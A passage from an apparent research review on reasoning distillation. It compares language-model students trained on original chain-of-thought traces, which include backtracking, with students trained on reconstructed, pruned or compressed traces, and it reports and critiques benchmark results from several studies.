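The chemistry study did not train a student on traces that Kimi K3 wrote without seeing the product. In other experiments that include this kind of control, researchers choose a teacher whose original traces are public, have another model reconstruct the traces from the teacher's answers, and train identical students on the two versions. The reconstructing model usually sees only the question, the final answer and perhaps a summary, whereas the trace writer could see a complete earlier trace in the solution-guided fine-tuning that lowered one student's MATH-500 score by 27 points.

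### Inverted traces against R1's own

Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. Their trace writer, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, received the question, R1's answer and, in one version, a summary of R1's trace. They trained it on either R1's original traces for other questions or traces from a far weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They tested the students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on MATH-500, JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from India's engineering entrance exam) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

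| Training text | MATH-500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 / 42.1 | 28.3 / 16.6 | 28.9 / 13.1 |
| R1's answers only | 61.0 / 44.0 | 21.6 / 17.2 | 25.4 / 9.6 |
| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0 / 45.8 | 24.0 / 18.2 | 25.6 / 11.7 |
| R1's original traces | 72.2 / 59.6 | 43.7 / 23.8 | 33.2 / 9.8 |
| Inverted, learned from R1, summary seen | 74.4 / 59.2 | 37.1 / 26.1 | 32.2 / 9.9 |
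| Inverted, learned from R1, no summary | 74.1 / 62.0 | 33.2 / 25.2 | 29.1 / 8.6 |
| Inverted, learned from weak model, summary seen | 71.8 / 50.2 | 36.3 / 24.2 | 30.9 / 8.8 |
| Inverted, learned from weak model, no summary | 66.4 / 44.8 | 29.7 / 16.3 | 26.2 / 9.2 |

*Accuracy (%), with the Qwen student first and the Llama student second.*

The Qwen student scored 74.4% on MATH-500 after training on the best inverted traces and 72.2% after training on the originals. The difference is 11 problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. Before training on either set, the student already scored 71.2%, so MATH-500 reveals little about the effect of either one. The results on JEEBench are more informative, because R1's original traces raised the student's score by 15.4 points and the best inverted traces raised it by 8.8, less than three-fifths as much.

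The Llama student doesn't fit this pattern. It did slightly better on JEEBench with inverted traces (26.1% against 23.8%) and about equally well on MATH-500. But when the trace writer had learned from the weaker model, Llama scored only 50.2% on MATH-500, compared with 59.6% with the originals. According to the paper's text, the Qwen student matched the originals on JEEBench in this condition, but the scores in the paper's table are 36.3% and 43.7%.

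Averaged over both students and all three tests, training on inverted traces gave scores 0.6 points lower than training on the originals when the trace writer had learned from R1 and was given a summary, and 1.7 points lower without the summary. When the trace writer had learned from the weaker model, the gaps were 3.4 points with the summary and 8.3 without it. The 0.6-point result is of limited practical use, because anyone who can train a trace writer on R1's originals could train the student on them directly.

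### Whether inversion removes dead ends

When students trained on inverted traces do better, Zhang and colleagues credit the removal of R1's backtracking and dead ends, which they regard as noise. If so, tidy traces would teach better than traces that include search. But the paper doesn't count backtracking in either set of traces, and most of what it does report is evidence against their explanation.

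The inverted traces from the R1-trained writer were 94% as long as the originals with a summary and 98% as long without. Removing dead ends should have shortened them more, which suggests that dead ends remained. The writer was also trained to predict original traces word for word, dead ends included, so its training favored reproducing them. The summaries may also have helped preserve the backtracking, since the instructions for writing them were to include pivots after failed attempts.

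The printed examples aren't especially clean either. Besides the vector problem with its "Wait, let me check", the paper prints an inverted trace for a puzzle about a platoon that has two soldiers left over when divided into groups of 7 or of 12. The task is to find how many soldiers to add so that both divisions come out even. For a platoon of 86, the trace calculates 84 − 86 = −2, rejects that result as impossible, and then works out that the next multiple of 84 is always 82 away. This is a real self-correction, although the trace's writer had the answer from the start. Near the end, the same trace leaves an error uncorrected, writing 84 + (84 − 2) = 82.

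On a scale of 0 to 100, the four kinds of inverted trace had word overlaps with R1's originals of 64.4, 57.1, 52.8 and 49.0, in the order of the table. The more a kind of trace overlapped with the originals, the higher the average score of the students trained on it. This doesn't prove that the dead ends were useful, because a writer trained on a weak model's traces probably makes more mistakes too. But it is some evidence against the theory that inversion helps by departing from the originals.

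The few wins could be due to chance. A small Qwen model may also rewrite R1's reasoning in wording that is easier for small students to predict. Llama's gains suggest that this effect wouldn't require the student and the rewriting model to be from the same family.

The researchers got much tidier text when they prompted the Qwen model for a trace without training it first. These reconstructions were only about a sixth as long as the originals, although the prompt asked for doubts and rejected alternatives. On the platoon puzzle, the prompted trace reaches 82 in its first paragraph and then reaches it again under three more headings. Zhang and colleagues trained no student on this text, so their experiment compares two kinds of long, hesitant trace and provides little evidence about tidy ones.

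### Prompted reconstructions against originals

Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, trained students on prompted reconstructions. They used teachers from four open model families, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and MiMo, whose original traces are available. For each teacher, they kept the questions and final responses fixed and varied the traces. DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM each wrote one set of traces after seeing the question and the teacher's response. A four-billion-parameter model trained to prefer original traces to prompted ones wrote another set from the same information. The paper calls this method FOPL (final-output preference learning). The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, had no prior training as a reasoning model and trained on up to 5,000 mathematics problems.

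| Teacher | Prompted reconstructions (three writers) | FOPL reconstructions | Original traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 26.9–33.4 | 40.1 | 36.5 |
| Kimi | 30.7–32.6 | 35.3 | 33.9 |
| GLM | 30.4–30.7 | 35.0 | 33.9 |
| MiMo | 19.3–25.8 | 31.9 | 27.3 |

*Average accuracy (%) on two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH-500) and two science tests (GPQA and OpenBookQA), calculated from the paper's scores. The untrained student averaged 11.5.*

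All twelve students trained on prompted reconstructions did worse on average than the student trained on the same teacher's originals. In three cases, the model reconstructed reasoning for a response from its own model family, so the two sets of traces differed mainly in whether the model writing them had seen the response. Those three students scored 1.6 to 3.1 points lower than the students trained on originals.

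The effect is in the same direction as in Lee and colleagues' study, where the student lost 16 points on MATH-500 after training on traces written towards a known answer. Shen and colleagues also prompted for reasoning that arrives at the given answer, the kind of instruction that caused most of the loss in Lee's study. The smaller effect is unsurprising too, because Lee and colleagues found that such traces damage a model that is already strong but only reduce the gains of one with room to improve, and Shen's student had almost no initial ability to lose.

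Leaving out a safety test, however, students trained on FOPL reconstructions outscored those trained on the originals for every teacher, by an average of 1.1 to 4.6 points. On the safety test, the originals did better for three teachers and tied for the fourth. The paper includes that test in its average, which puts FOPL ahead for two teachers and behind for two. On the two mathematics tests alone, FOPL did better in six of eight comparisons.

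These scores measure reasoning only loosely. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, yet no student in the comparison reached 20%. On OpenBookQA, which also has four options, the untrained student scored 0.2%. A model can fall that far below chance only if it usually fails to give an answer the scoring program can read. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the student learning to finish its response and state its choice. It also learned quickly, since training on a quarter of the FOPL traces for DeepSeek's responses produced about four-fifths of the full set's gain on GSM8K.

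Trace length matters for the comparison with originals because a student with 1.5 billion parameters may have trouble finishing its answers if it imitates a frontier model's long traces. The paper limited GSM8K answers to 8,192 tokens, but reports neither the length of the training traces nor the share of answers that reached the limit. If the FOPL traces were shorter than the originals, the student trained on them could have scored higher because it learned to finish within the limit.

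Shen and colleagues don't count backtracking either. The one reconstruction they print in full solves for how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The trace gets seven values from the divisors of 24, checks each one, and then checks whether any other value could work. It contains plenty of verification and no dead ends, but the problem is easy enough that an original trace might not contain any dead ends either.

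A control experiment gives better evidence of what the originals contribute. The researchers trained the same trace writer on the same originals by plain imitation, without prompted traces as examples of what to avoid. Students trained on its output averaged 28.7% with DeepSeek as the teacher, compared with 40.1% for FOPL. Learning to tell originals from prompted reconstructions made the writer a much better source of training text, so the originals evidently have some useful feature that prompted reconstructions lack. That feature could be search, the order in which a trace reveals the answer, or simply a more natural style, but nobody has measured which.

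Shen and colleagues also built their own version of Trace Inversion, using R1's traces to train the model that reconstructs traces. Students trained on its output averaged only 16–20% across three teachers, well below every prompted reconstruction. This is a problem for the view that tidier traces are always worse, since the inverted traces in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were long and full of backtracking. It also contradicts the near-tie that Zhang and colleagues found. The smaller student and the mismatch between R1's older style of reasoning and the newer teachers' responses may each explain some of the difference.

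GPT-5.6-Luna is a closed model, so its original traces were not available for comparison. A student trained only on its visible responses scored 42.8% on GSM8K, up from 27.2%, and a student also trained on FOPL traces scored 51.8%. Training on the tidy responses alone produced well over half of the total gain.

Two other reconstruction methods add little to the comparison. Wang and colleagues tested RECAST's full pipeline on a single MATH-500 problem and reported no student results. REER (reverse-engineered reasoning), which Shen and colleagues mention as related work, reconstructs reasoning from good examples of open-ended writing, which has no single right answer to score.

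### The same answers with two sources of trace

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) reports that a student trained on reconstructed traces did better at programming than one trained on the teacher's own reasoning. Both students trained on the same answers, from 5,000 turns of coding work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One student also trained on the reasoning text published with those turns. The other trained on traces that a Qwen model wrote in the style of its own model family after seeing the conversation and the answer. Both students started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a member of that family.

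The student trained on reconstructed traces outscored the one trained on originals on two sets of short programming problems, by 68.3% to 64.6% on HumanEval+ and by 59.5% to 52.4% on MBPP+. Wang suggests that a student learns more easily from reasoning in a familiar style.

There was only one run per condition, and the HumanEval+ difference is six problems. That is very weak evidence, because the score of the student trained on Fable 5's text varied widely at successive checkpoints, from 66.5% to 61.6%, 33.5% and then 64.6%. When it scored 66.5%, it led the student trained on reconstructed traces by ten points. The MBPP+ result is more convincing, because the student trained on reconstructed traces led at all five checkpoints, by between 2 and 15 points. However, checkpoints from the same run are not independent. Wang also has a commercial interest in the result, since Wang promotes a data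 service that supplies traces of this kind.

The Fable 5 text may not be the model's original reasoning. Wang calls it the real trace, but also writes that no provider supplies the real trace, and Anthropic's interface normally returns a summary or an empty field. If the published text consisted of summaries, the experiment compared reconstructed traces with summaries, not with originals. Students trained on reconstructions should then score higher, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the Qwen student scored 63.0% on MATH-500 after training on summaries and answers, and 71.8% or more after training on inverted traces based on those summaries.

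To check how natural the reconstructions looked, Wang had GPT-6.1-SOL, an OpenAI model, estimate the probability that each trace was genuine. Real Qwen traces averaged 0.66 and reconstructed ones 0.68. The average rose to 0.82 when a second model picked the best of four reconstructions. Because these selected reconstructions scored higher than real traces, the estimates probably measure how typical a trace looks, which doesn't show whether its search is real.

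Wang found that two of the other students fell into loops, where they repeated sentences with small variations or rederived results they already had. One had trained on GPT-6.1-SOL's answers with traces reconstructed by Wang's version of Trace Inversion. It peaked at 22.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.6% on MBPP+, then dropped to 3.7% and 6.6% by the end of training. The other had trained on answers and original traces from Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger model from the student's own family. Its MBPP+ score fell from 52.1% to 14.3% between consecutive checkpoints.

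Looping is a failure to backtrack, though it is nearly the opposite of what a tidy trace should teach. The student keeps returning to an earlier point but never takes a different path from it. If the repeated sentences contain "wait" or "alternatively", a phrase count will record the loop as frequent backtracking. One of the looping students learned from original traces, so reconstruction can't fully explain the looping.

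Wang suggests that students loop when their teacher was itself distilled from another model, and compares the problem to second-hand smoke. The experiment's own results count against this explanation, because the model that wrote the successful reconstructions had learned its style from Qwen3.8-Max. Its traces were therefore at least as second-hand as those that produced the loops. Wang doesn't report how many answers looped.

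Wang's version of Trace Inversion also seems to differ from the original. Wang describes its traces as numbered steps in a generic voice that often restate the answer. That description fits the prompted reconstruction that Zhang and colleagues print better than their inverted one, which rambles and includes second-guessing. Shen's team and Wang each implemented Trace Inversion as a baseline for their own method, so its poor scores in their papers may reflect those versions more than inversion in general.

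### Scripted reflection

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared natural traces with constructed ones designed to include reflection. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200,000 traces for competition mathematics problems. For the constructed traces, an ordinary chat model, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, worked through a sequence of set actions, such as clarifying the question, breaking it down and solving a step. OpenAI's o1-mini wrote the reflection steps, which included self-correction. The natural traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that backtracks without scripted steps. Both sets included only traces that reached the right answer.

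| Training | Traces | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Constructed | 48.2 | 2.9 | 21.0 | 18.1 |
| Fine-tuning | Natural | 54.1 | 3.5 | 21.8 | 32.0 |
| With reinforcement learning added | Constructed | 52.4 | 2.7 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| With reinforcement learning added | Natural | 59.4 | 4.0 | 25.2 | 34.6 |

*Accuracy (%).*

The student trained on natural traces scored higher on every test, though the AIME differences amount to less than one problem out of 30. The gaps were largest on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects and is unlike the training problems. There the student trained on natural traces led by 13.9 points after fine-tuning alone and by 15.4 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning improved both students' scores on MATH-500, but only the natural-trace student improved on TheoremQA, which tests the use of theorems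 from several fields. Yeo and colleagues conclude that constructed patterns generalise less well and that models trained on them gain less from reinforcement learning.

QwQ wrote only one of the two sets, so its greater skill may explain part of the gap. Scripted reflection may also come at the wrong moments, since a fixed menu of actions can call for reflection when there is nothing to correct. In the journey-learning experiment, by contrast, each scripted detour responded to an actual wrong step, and students trained on these detours scored about eight points higher than those who saw none. The two results suggest that scripted search can be better than none and natural search better still, but no one has tested all three with a single teacher.

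Yeo and colleagues separately tested short, direct solutions, using a specialised mathematics model as the teacher. The student's MATH-500 score levelled off below 55%, no matter how many of these solutions they added. With QwQ's traces, the score passed 70% and was still rising. Nobody had tidied the direct solutions after the model wrote them, so text can apparently limit a student in this way even if its writer never saw the answer. Again, though, QwQ may simply have been the better teacher.

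### When the teacher thinks out of sight

A teacher can also produce tidier text by doing more of its thinking outside that text. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, researchers used data from Gemini 3 Pro to train Qwen3.5-9B to operate websites. The student completed 41.5% of the test tasks after training on data the teacher produced with a reduced thinking budget, but only 24.4% when the teacher had a larger budget. This was below the untrained student's 31.0% and the 33.6% it reached when the researchers removed the reasoning altogether.

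The larger budget did not make the visible reasoning longer. The paper's hypothesis is that Gemini deliberated more internally and wrote out only a condensed version, which left the student less to learn from. If that is right, the result is unusually direct evidence about hidden reasoning, because the teacher and student stayed the same and only the amount of visible deliberation changed.

But the researchers did not measure how much deliberation the visible text contained. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest nearly the opposite, that the reduced budget may have helped because concise reasoning gives the student a cleaner signal. Counting the alternatives considered and abandoned in each set of text could have helped to choose between these two explanations of the 17-point gap.

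The teacher also performed worse with the larger budget, completing 64–79% of its tasks on the six training sites, compared with 69–85% with the smaller one. The students trained only on trajectories that a judge model had marked as successful, and the two training sets were similar in size (15,351 and 16,353 steps), so a shortage of examples can't explain the result. The larger-budget trajectories may still have been of lower quality or come from easier tasks.

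### What accuracy scores leave unmeasured

None of these comparisons reports how often the trained students doubted a step, checked it or recovered from an error. Their accuracy scores combine several kinds of failure, including failing to finish and finishing with a wrong answer, which need different remedies. Lee and colleagues found both problems. Their student trained on traces written towards the answer failed to finish more often than the one trained on answer-blind traces, and it was still 9.5 points behind on problems that both students answered. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the gap on such problems was 21.1 points, and 12.6% of the first student's attempts produced no usable answer, compared with 1.8% for the student trained on answer-blind traces.

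Equal scores can be just as misleading. In the earlier example of 50-step problems, a student that makes errors on 2% of steps but repairs 70% of them solves about 74%. A student that makes errors on 0.6% of steps and never repairs them does equally well. On unfamiliar problems where both students make errors on 5% of steps, the first solves about 47% if it still repairs 70% of its errors, while the second solves about 8%.

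A direct test would be to give both students the same partial solution with a mistake in it and count how often each goes back and fixes it. Zhang, Shen, Yeo and their colleagues all had suitable pairs of students, but none of them reported such a test in their papers.

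## When removing dead ends does no harm or helps

Some experiments count against the case for backtracking. Students trained on shorter, tidier traces sometimes match or beat students trained on the originals, and reasoning models often perform nearly as well when their thinking is cut short. Whether these results conflict with the earlier ones depends mostly on what the researchers removed, because a trace can lose repetition or needless checking and still include every real recovery from a mistake. The student's size also matters, since a very small model may be unable to use a long search. So does the choice of test problems. Kim and colleagues' work on task coverage suggests that losing expressions of doubt does most harm on unfamiliar ones.

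### Checking an answer that is already right

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight open reasoning models do after they reach an answer. A language model marked each candidate answer in a trace, and the researchers counted everything after the first one as reflection. They collected 3,427 responses per model on five mathematics tests. Over 90% of reflections left a right answer right or repeated the same wrong one, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17–48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

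The 2% figure understates the value of reflection. A model that is usually right the first time has few errors to fix, and every further confirmation lowers the percentage. A more useful measure is the share of wrong first answers that the extra thinking corrects, which the paper's early-stopping experiment lets us estimate roughly. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.7% when it finished its reasoning and 80.9% when a small detector stopped it at the first candidate answer. Continuing therefore removed about a fifth of its errors (3.8 of 19.1 points), and more than half on MATH-500 (3.0 of 5.6). These shares are too high if the detector sometimes misclassified an intermediate result as an answer.

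The count also leaves out everything before the first answer, where most dead ends probably occur. In the 24 puzzle, for example, a solver who gives up on 8 × 3 hasn't proposed an answer yet. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) reports that cutting the text after the answer hardly changed the accuracy of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, but heavy cuts before the answer lowered it, especially on AIME 2024. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a less selective cut that removed 67.4% of the reasoning tokens and reduced accuracy by 8.6%.

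These measurements describe models during inference. To test what unproductive checking contributes to training, Kang and colleagues took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting every trace at its first candidate answer, then at its second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model write the final response from there. All six sets had the same number of tokens, so the set with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems, while the set with the longest covered 3,405.

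Training on the longest traces gave scores about four points higher than training on the shortest, averaged over two student models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. So removing checks that mostly changed nothing did some harm, though not by weakening self-correction. Kang and colleagues suggest that the repeated checks expose the student to several routes to the same answer.

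Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling the Essence*, cut training text by length instead. Each full sequence consisted of the question, the trace and the written-up answer, and they kept only the first half. Across 30 settings, students with four and eight billion parameters retained 75% to 99% of the AIME accuracy they reached with full sequences, averaging about 91%. Students trained on the second half did much worse.

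In a sample of the training texts, the first correct derivation of the answer tended to come near the midpoint. Before it, the traces averaged 1.9 to 5.1 phrases such as "wait", depending on the dataset, and the text after it was mostly verification and restatement. The student was therefore still trained on examples of the teacher changing course, and the removed text was largely checking that came too late to matter, so this is not evidence against backtracking. Chen and colleagues also used only sequences under 4,000 tokens, which excludes the long searches that hard problems tend to require.

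### Reflection that small students copy but can't use

A more serious objection to original traces is that a small student may learn the phrases of reflection without their function. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call this formalistic long-time thinking in *Marco-o1 v2*. In one of their examples, a user asks how to say that you study computer science without using the words "computer" or "science". The model finds a good description, then continues with "Alternatively", "Wait, perhaps" and "I think another way" until it reaches its length limit without answering.

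Yin and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on Sky-T1, a set of traces from QwQ that had worked well for a 32-billion-parameter student. All four got worse on nearly every test.

| Student | MATH | Planning (Blocksworld) | Instructions in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 / 44.0 / 51.4 | 10.0 / 2.0 / 12.4 | 76.2 / 31.6 / 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 / 61.6 / 64.0 | 10.6 / 0.4 / 12.0 | 72.8 / 24.5 / 73.4 |
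| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.4 / 34.4 / 46.8 | 1.0 / 0.0 / 5.4 | 43.8 / 11.8 / 51.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.0 / 19.0 / 38.6 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 5.6 | 47.8 / 10.0 / 50.6 |

*Accuracy (%) before training, after training on Sky-T1, and after training on the replacement traces.*

However, the replacement traces also included reflection and backtracking, so they were not tidy. Yin and colleagues built them by tree search, with Qwen2.5-72B writing the steps. When a path reached a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B took over with a set phrase announcing a mistake, and the search could return to an earlier step. The students that improved had therefore trained on traces that responded to actual errors and then finished. The large gaps in planning and instruction-following may also depend on which tasks each dataset covered.

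This seems to contradict Yeo and colleagues, whose Llama-3.1-8B student did better with natural QwQ traces than with scripted ones. But they used about 200,000 traces, while Sky-T1 has about 17,000, so a small student may need many examples before it benefits from long reflection.

Runaway thinking also has causes other than large-teacher traces. After fine-tuning on the replacement traces, the Llama student left only 1.8% of the planning problems unanswered. Yin and colleagues then applied direct preference optimisation, using pairs of right and wrong paths from the same search trees, and the share of unanswered problems rose to 93.6%. They brought it back down to about 10% by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss and making other changes.

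Very small students may gain little from any long trace. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters stayed close to their AIME scores from before training, whatever share of the sequence they trained on. Their four-billion-parameter student learned about as much from an eight-billion-parameter teacher as from one four times larger. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, for the related finding that smaller models don't necessarily learn better from much larger teachers. These results are a reason to match traces to the student, but they would justify removing dead ends only if a small student did better without them.

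### Failed attempts that mislead the model

Dead ends may also do harm while a model is answering. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), working at Meta, collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models on mathematics and science problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a graph of steps and marked those in abandoned branches. The failed-step fraction is

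FSF = failed steps / all steps

Among traces for the same question, those with a smaller fraction of steps in dead ends were more often right, for all ten models and both subjects. Longer traces and those with more reviewing tended to be wrong more often, but this pattern was less consistent. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each AIME 2025 problem and picked the one with the lowest dead-end fraction, accuracy was roughly 5 to 13 points higher than with a random pick.

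None of this means that backtracking causes errors. Someone who happens to begin the 24 puzzle with 8 ÷ 3 will reach the right answer without any failed steps, while someone who has made six failed attempts is more likely to be stuck. Comparing traces for the same question removes the effect of its difficulty but not the effect of luck.

To look for a cause, Feng and colleagues edited traces that had ended in a wrong answer. They cut a trace just before or just after a failed branch, then had the model continue from there eight times.

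| Model | Branch | Failed branch kept | Branch removed | Branch replaced by a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

*Share of continuations that reached the right answer (%).*

Removing the failed branch added 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts bias what the model writes next, even after it has backtracked. But they edited only traces known to end badly, and deleting almost any late passage from such a trace should help by undoing part of what went wrong. Deleting successful passages of the same length would show how much of the gain is specific to failed branches.

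Even taken at face value, the experiment supports good backtracking. Removing a failed branch returns the model to an earlier point with no trace of the failure, as an ideal backtrack would. The models did worse on their own because their backtracking was less complete. Feng and colleagues did not train a student model, and they leave open how training produces these habits. A student trained on traces without failed branches might avoid the bias, or it might follow its first wrong branch to the end.

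### Repeated approaches and wrong approaches

In the most informative editing experiment, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025, *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought*) used a language model to divide traces from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 into separate approaches and group the similar ones. They deleted the repeats but kept at least one approach from each group, then made small edits to keep the text coherent. In a further version, they also deleted approaches that had led to a wrong conclusion.

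| Teacher and student | Original traces | Repeats removed | Wrong approaches also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, Qwen2.5-14B | 33.3 / 85.3 | 40.0 / 87.7 | 33.3 / 84.5 |
| QwQ, Llama-3.1-70B | 16.7 / 65.3 | 23.3 / 69.7 | 15.0 / 62.8 |
| R1, Qwen2.5-14B | 46.7 / 91.7 | 53.3 / 91.4 | 40.0 / 88.2 |
| R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 / 61.7 | 8.3 / 62.8 | 6.7 / 65.5 |

*Accuracy (%) on AIME 2024, then MATH-500.*

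Removing only repeats from the traces helped or made little difference. Removing wrong approaches as well lowered the MATH-500 scores of three students by 3 to 7 points, while the smallest student gained almost three. Luo and colleagues explain the losses by noting that many of the deleted mistakes were later corrected in the trace, and that the deletions left the students with fewer distinct approaches to learn from. Zhang and colleagues consider backtracking and dead ends noise, which may be true of repetition but not of mistakes that are later corrected.

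The AIME results are less reliable than they look, since changes of two or three problems may be noise. With R1's traces and the Qwen student, deleting a single repeated approach lowered the score from 46.7 to 38.3, yet deleting all of them raised it to 53.3, for no obvious reason. The fully pruned traces are the nearest thing in this literature to coherent traces without mistaken approaches, and the first three students scored only 0.8 to 3.5 points lower on MATH-500 with them than with the original traces. Both the training and the tests covered only mathematics.

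Jiang, Li and Ferraro (2025), in *DRP*, got a better result by pruning the students' own traces. The students were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which could already reason at length. Each wrote traces for school-level and harder mathematics problems. GPT-4o divided the traces into steps, labelled each step with the skill it used, and kept, shortened, merged or deleted it. The steps it could delete included backtracking. GPT-4o then rewrote the result in the student's tone.

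After training on the pruned traces, the larger student improved from 91.7% to 94.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while using about a third as many tokens. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 92.4% to 93.0%. It still solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, but used 43% fewer tokens. The smaller student gained 12.7 points on GSM8K and solved four more AIME problems.

The larger student is the model that lost so much accuracy when Kim and colleagues trained it on solution-guided traces. The pruned traces were even shorter, averaging about 330 tokens, so short training traces alone can't cause that kind of collapse. GPT-4o edited existing traces step by step, which probably preserved the reason for each move, while Kim and colleagues' model wrote new ones. Jiang and colleagues also included many easy problems, where there was little search to lose, and used LoRA, which trains a small set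 of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The study's own controls support the point about editing. When GPT-4o pruned traces without first dividing them into steps, the MATH-500 score fell to 88.6%. It fell to the same level when the student trained on GPT-4o's own short solutions, and that student also solved two fewer AIME problems and three fewer of the 40 AMC problems than before training.

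Jiang and colleagues call every test except GSM8K out-of-distribution, but those tests are all competition mathematics. They don't report how often the students backtracked before and after. The larger student still used almost 5,000 tokens per AIME answer, which left plenty of room to backtrack. Training on pruned text may have removed habits it didn't need while leaving intact a skill it had learned earlier.

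Reinforcement learning can produce a similar result without edited traces. *ExpThink* (2026) reports that words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" fell by 78.8% while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. The average trace also shrank from 218 steps to 81, so the number of these words per step fell by only about 43%. Kim and colleagues' direct penalty on doubt words did harm, probably because it applied even to correct responses. Rewarding short correct answers instead can leave useful doubts in place.

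### Compressing whole traces

A compressor that rewrites an entire trace removes wordiness, repetition, checks and dead ends together. The largest test of this is *Compress-Distill*, by Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026). Two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, each produced about 280,000 correct traces on mathematics, science, medicine and commonsense questions. Two other models rewrote each trace, with instructions to keep the essential logical steps, the key insights and the answer. The rewritten traces averaged between 8.6% and 21% of the original length.

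Training on the original traces gave higher overall accuracy than training on compressed ones in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. The best compressed traces retained about 96% of that accuracy, and the students' reasoning became 3 to 19 times shorter. The shorter reasoning can be worth the lost accuracy to someone who pays for every token.

| Student | All tests | Mathematics | Unfamiliar reasoning tests |
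|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.7 / 51.9 | 73.4 / 57.8 | 63.3 / 53.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 / 66.9 | 81.2 / 70.9 | 70.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 / 83.0 | 96.1 / 90.7 | 93.2 / 88.1 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 84.4 / 77.6 | 95.7 / 90.4 | 93.3 / 81.2 |

*Accuracy (%) after full fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120B's original traces, then on versions compressed by Llama-3.3-70B.*

Few studies of shortened traces test models on tasks so far from the training material. The unfamiliar tests include questions about everyday physics, reading comprehension and common misconceptions. The 20-billion-parameter student lost 12 points on these tests and five on mathematics, as the task-coverage argument would predict. The other students did not show this pattern. Such questions rarely need a long search, so a lack of backtracking may not explain the loss.

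Even the smallest student did better with original traces, which is evidence against the idea that small models don't benefit from long reasoning. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics with the Qwen teacher, where compressed traces raised the score from 67.1% to 70.2%. When trained on the original traces, this student hit the 8,192-token limit on 6% of all questions, and Griot and colleagues attribute its lower score to those unfinished answers.

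Mistakes by the compressors explain little of the general loss. A judge model rated about 98% of the compressed versions of the Qwen teacher's traces as faithful, under instructions that allowed false starts to be omitted. Length alone doesn't explain the loss either. When Griot and colleagues cut the Qwen teacher's originals off at the length of the shortest compressed traces, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.5% on mathematics, compared with 89.5% for the compressed versions. Truncation usually preserves a route to the answer when it keeps the first half of a trace, as Chen and colleagues did, but usually not when it keeps only the first tenth.

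If a developer has to train on short text, the explanation the teacher writes after its reasoning may be the best choice. Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Internalization Fails*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. These explanations gave the best balance of accuracy and length of any shortened target, and did better than generic summaries with the same number of tokens. Cutting reasoning off after a set number of tokens saved fewer tokens than expected, because the student wrote more afterwards.

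This finding is compatible with Li and colleagues' deletion test, in which training on such write-ups alone made a student model worse. Heddaya and colleagues compare shortened texts with one another and don't claim that any of them beats the full trace.

### Replacing corrections with confirmations

A second training experiment by Kang and colleagues produced the result that conflicts most directly with the case for backtracking. For each of about 6,000 problems, they found two traces by Qwen3-8B, one in which the model reached a wrong answer and later corrected it, and one in which every candidate answer was right. They built five training sets from the same problems, with corrections in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the traces, respectively.

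The share of training traces that contained a correction made no consistent difference to scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 44.1% after training with no corrections and 44.1% after training with a correction in every trace. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 26.9% and 26.6%. Training on more corrections didn't make the students better at correcting themselves either. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next candidate was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9% in all ten runs, with no upward trend.

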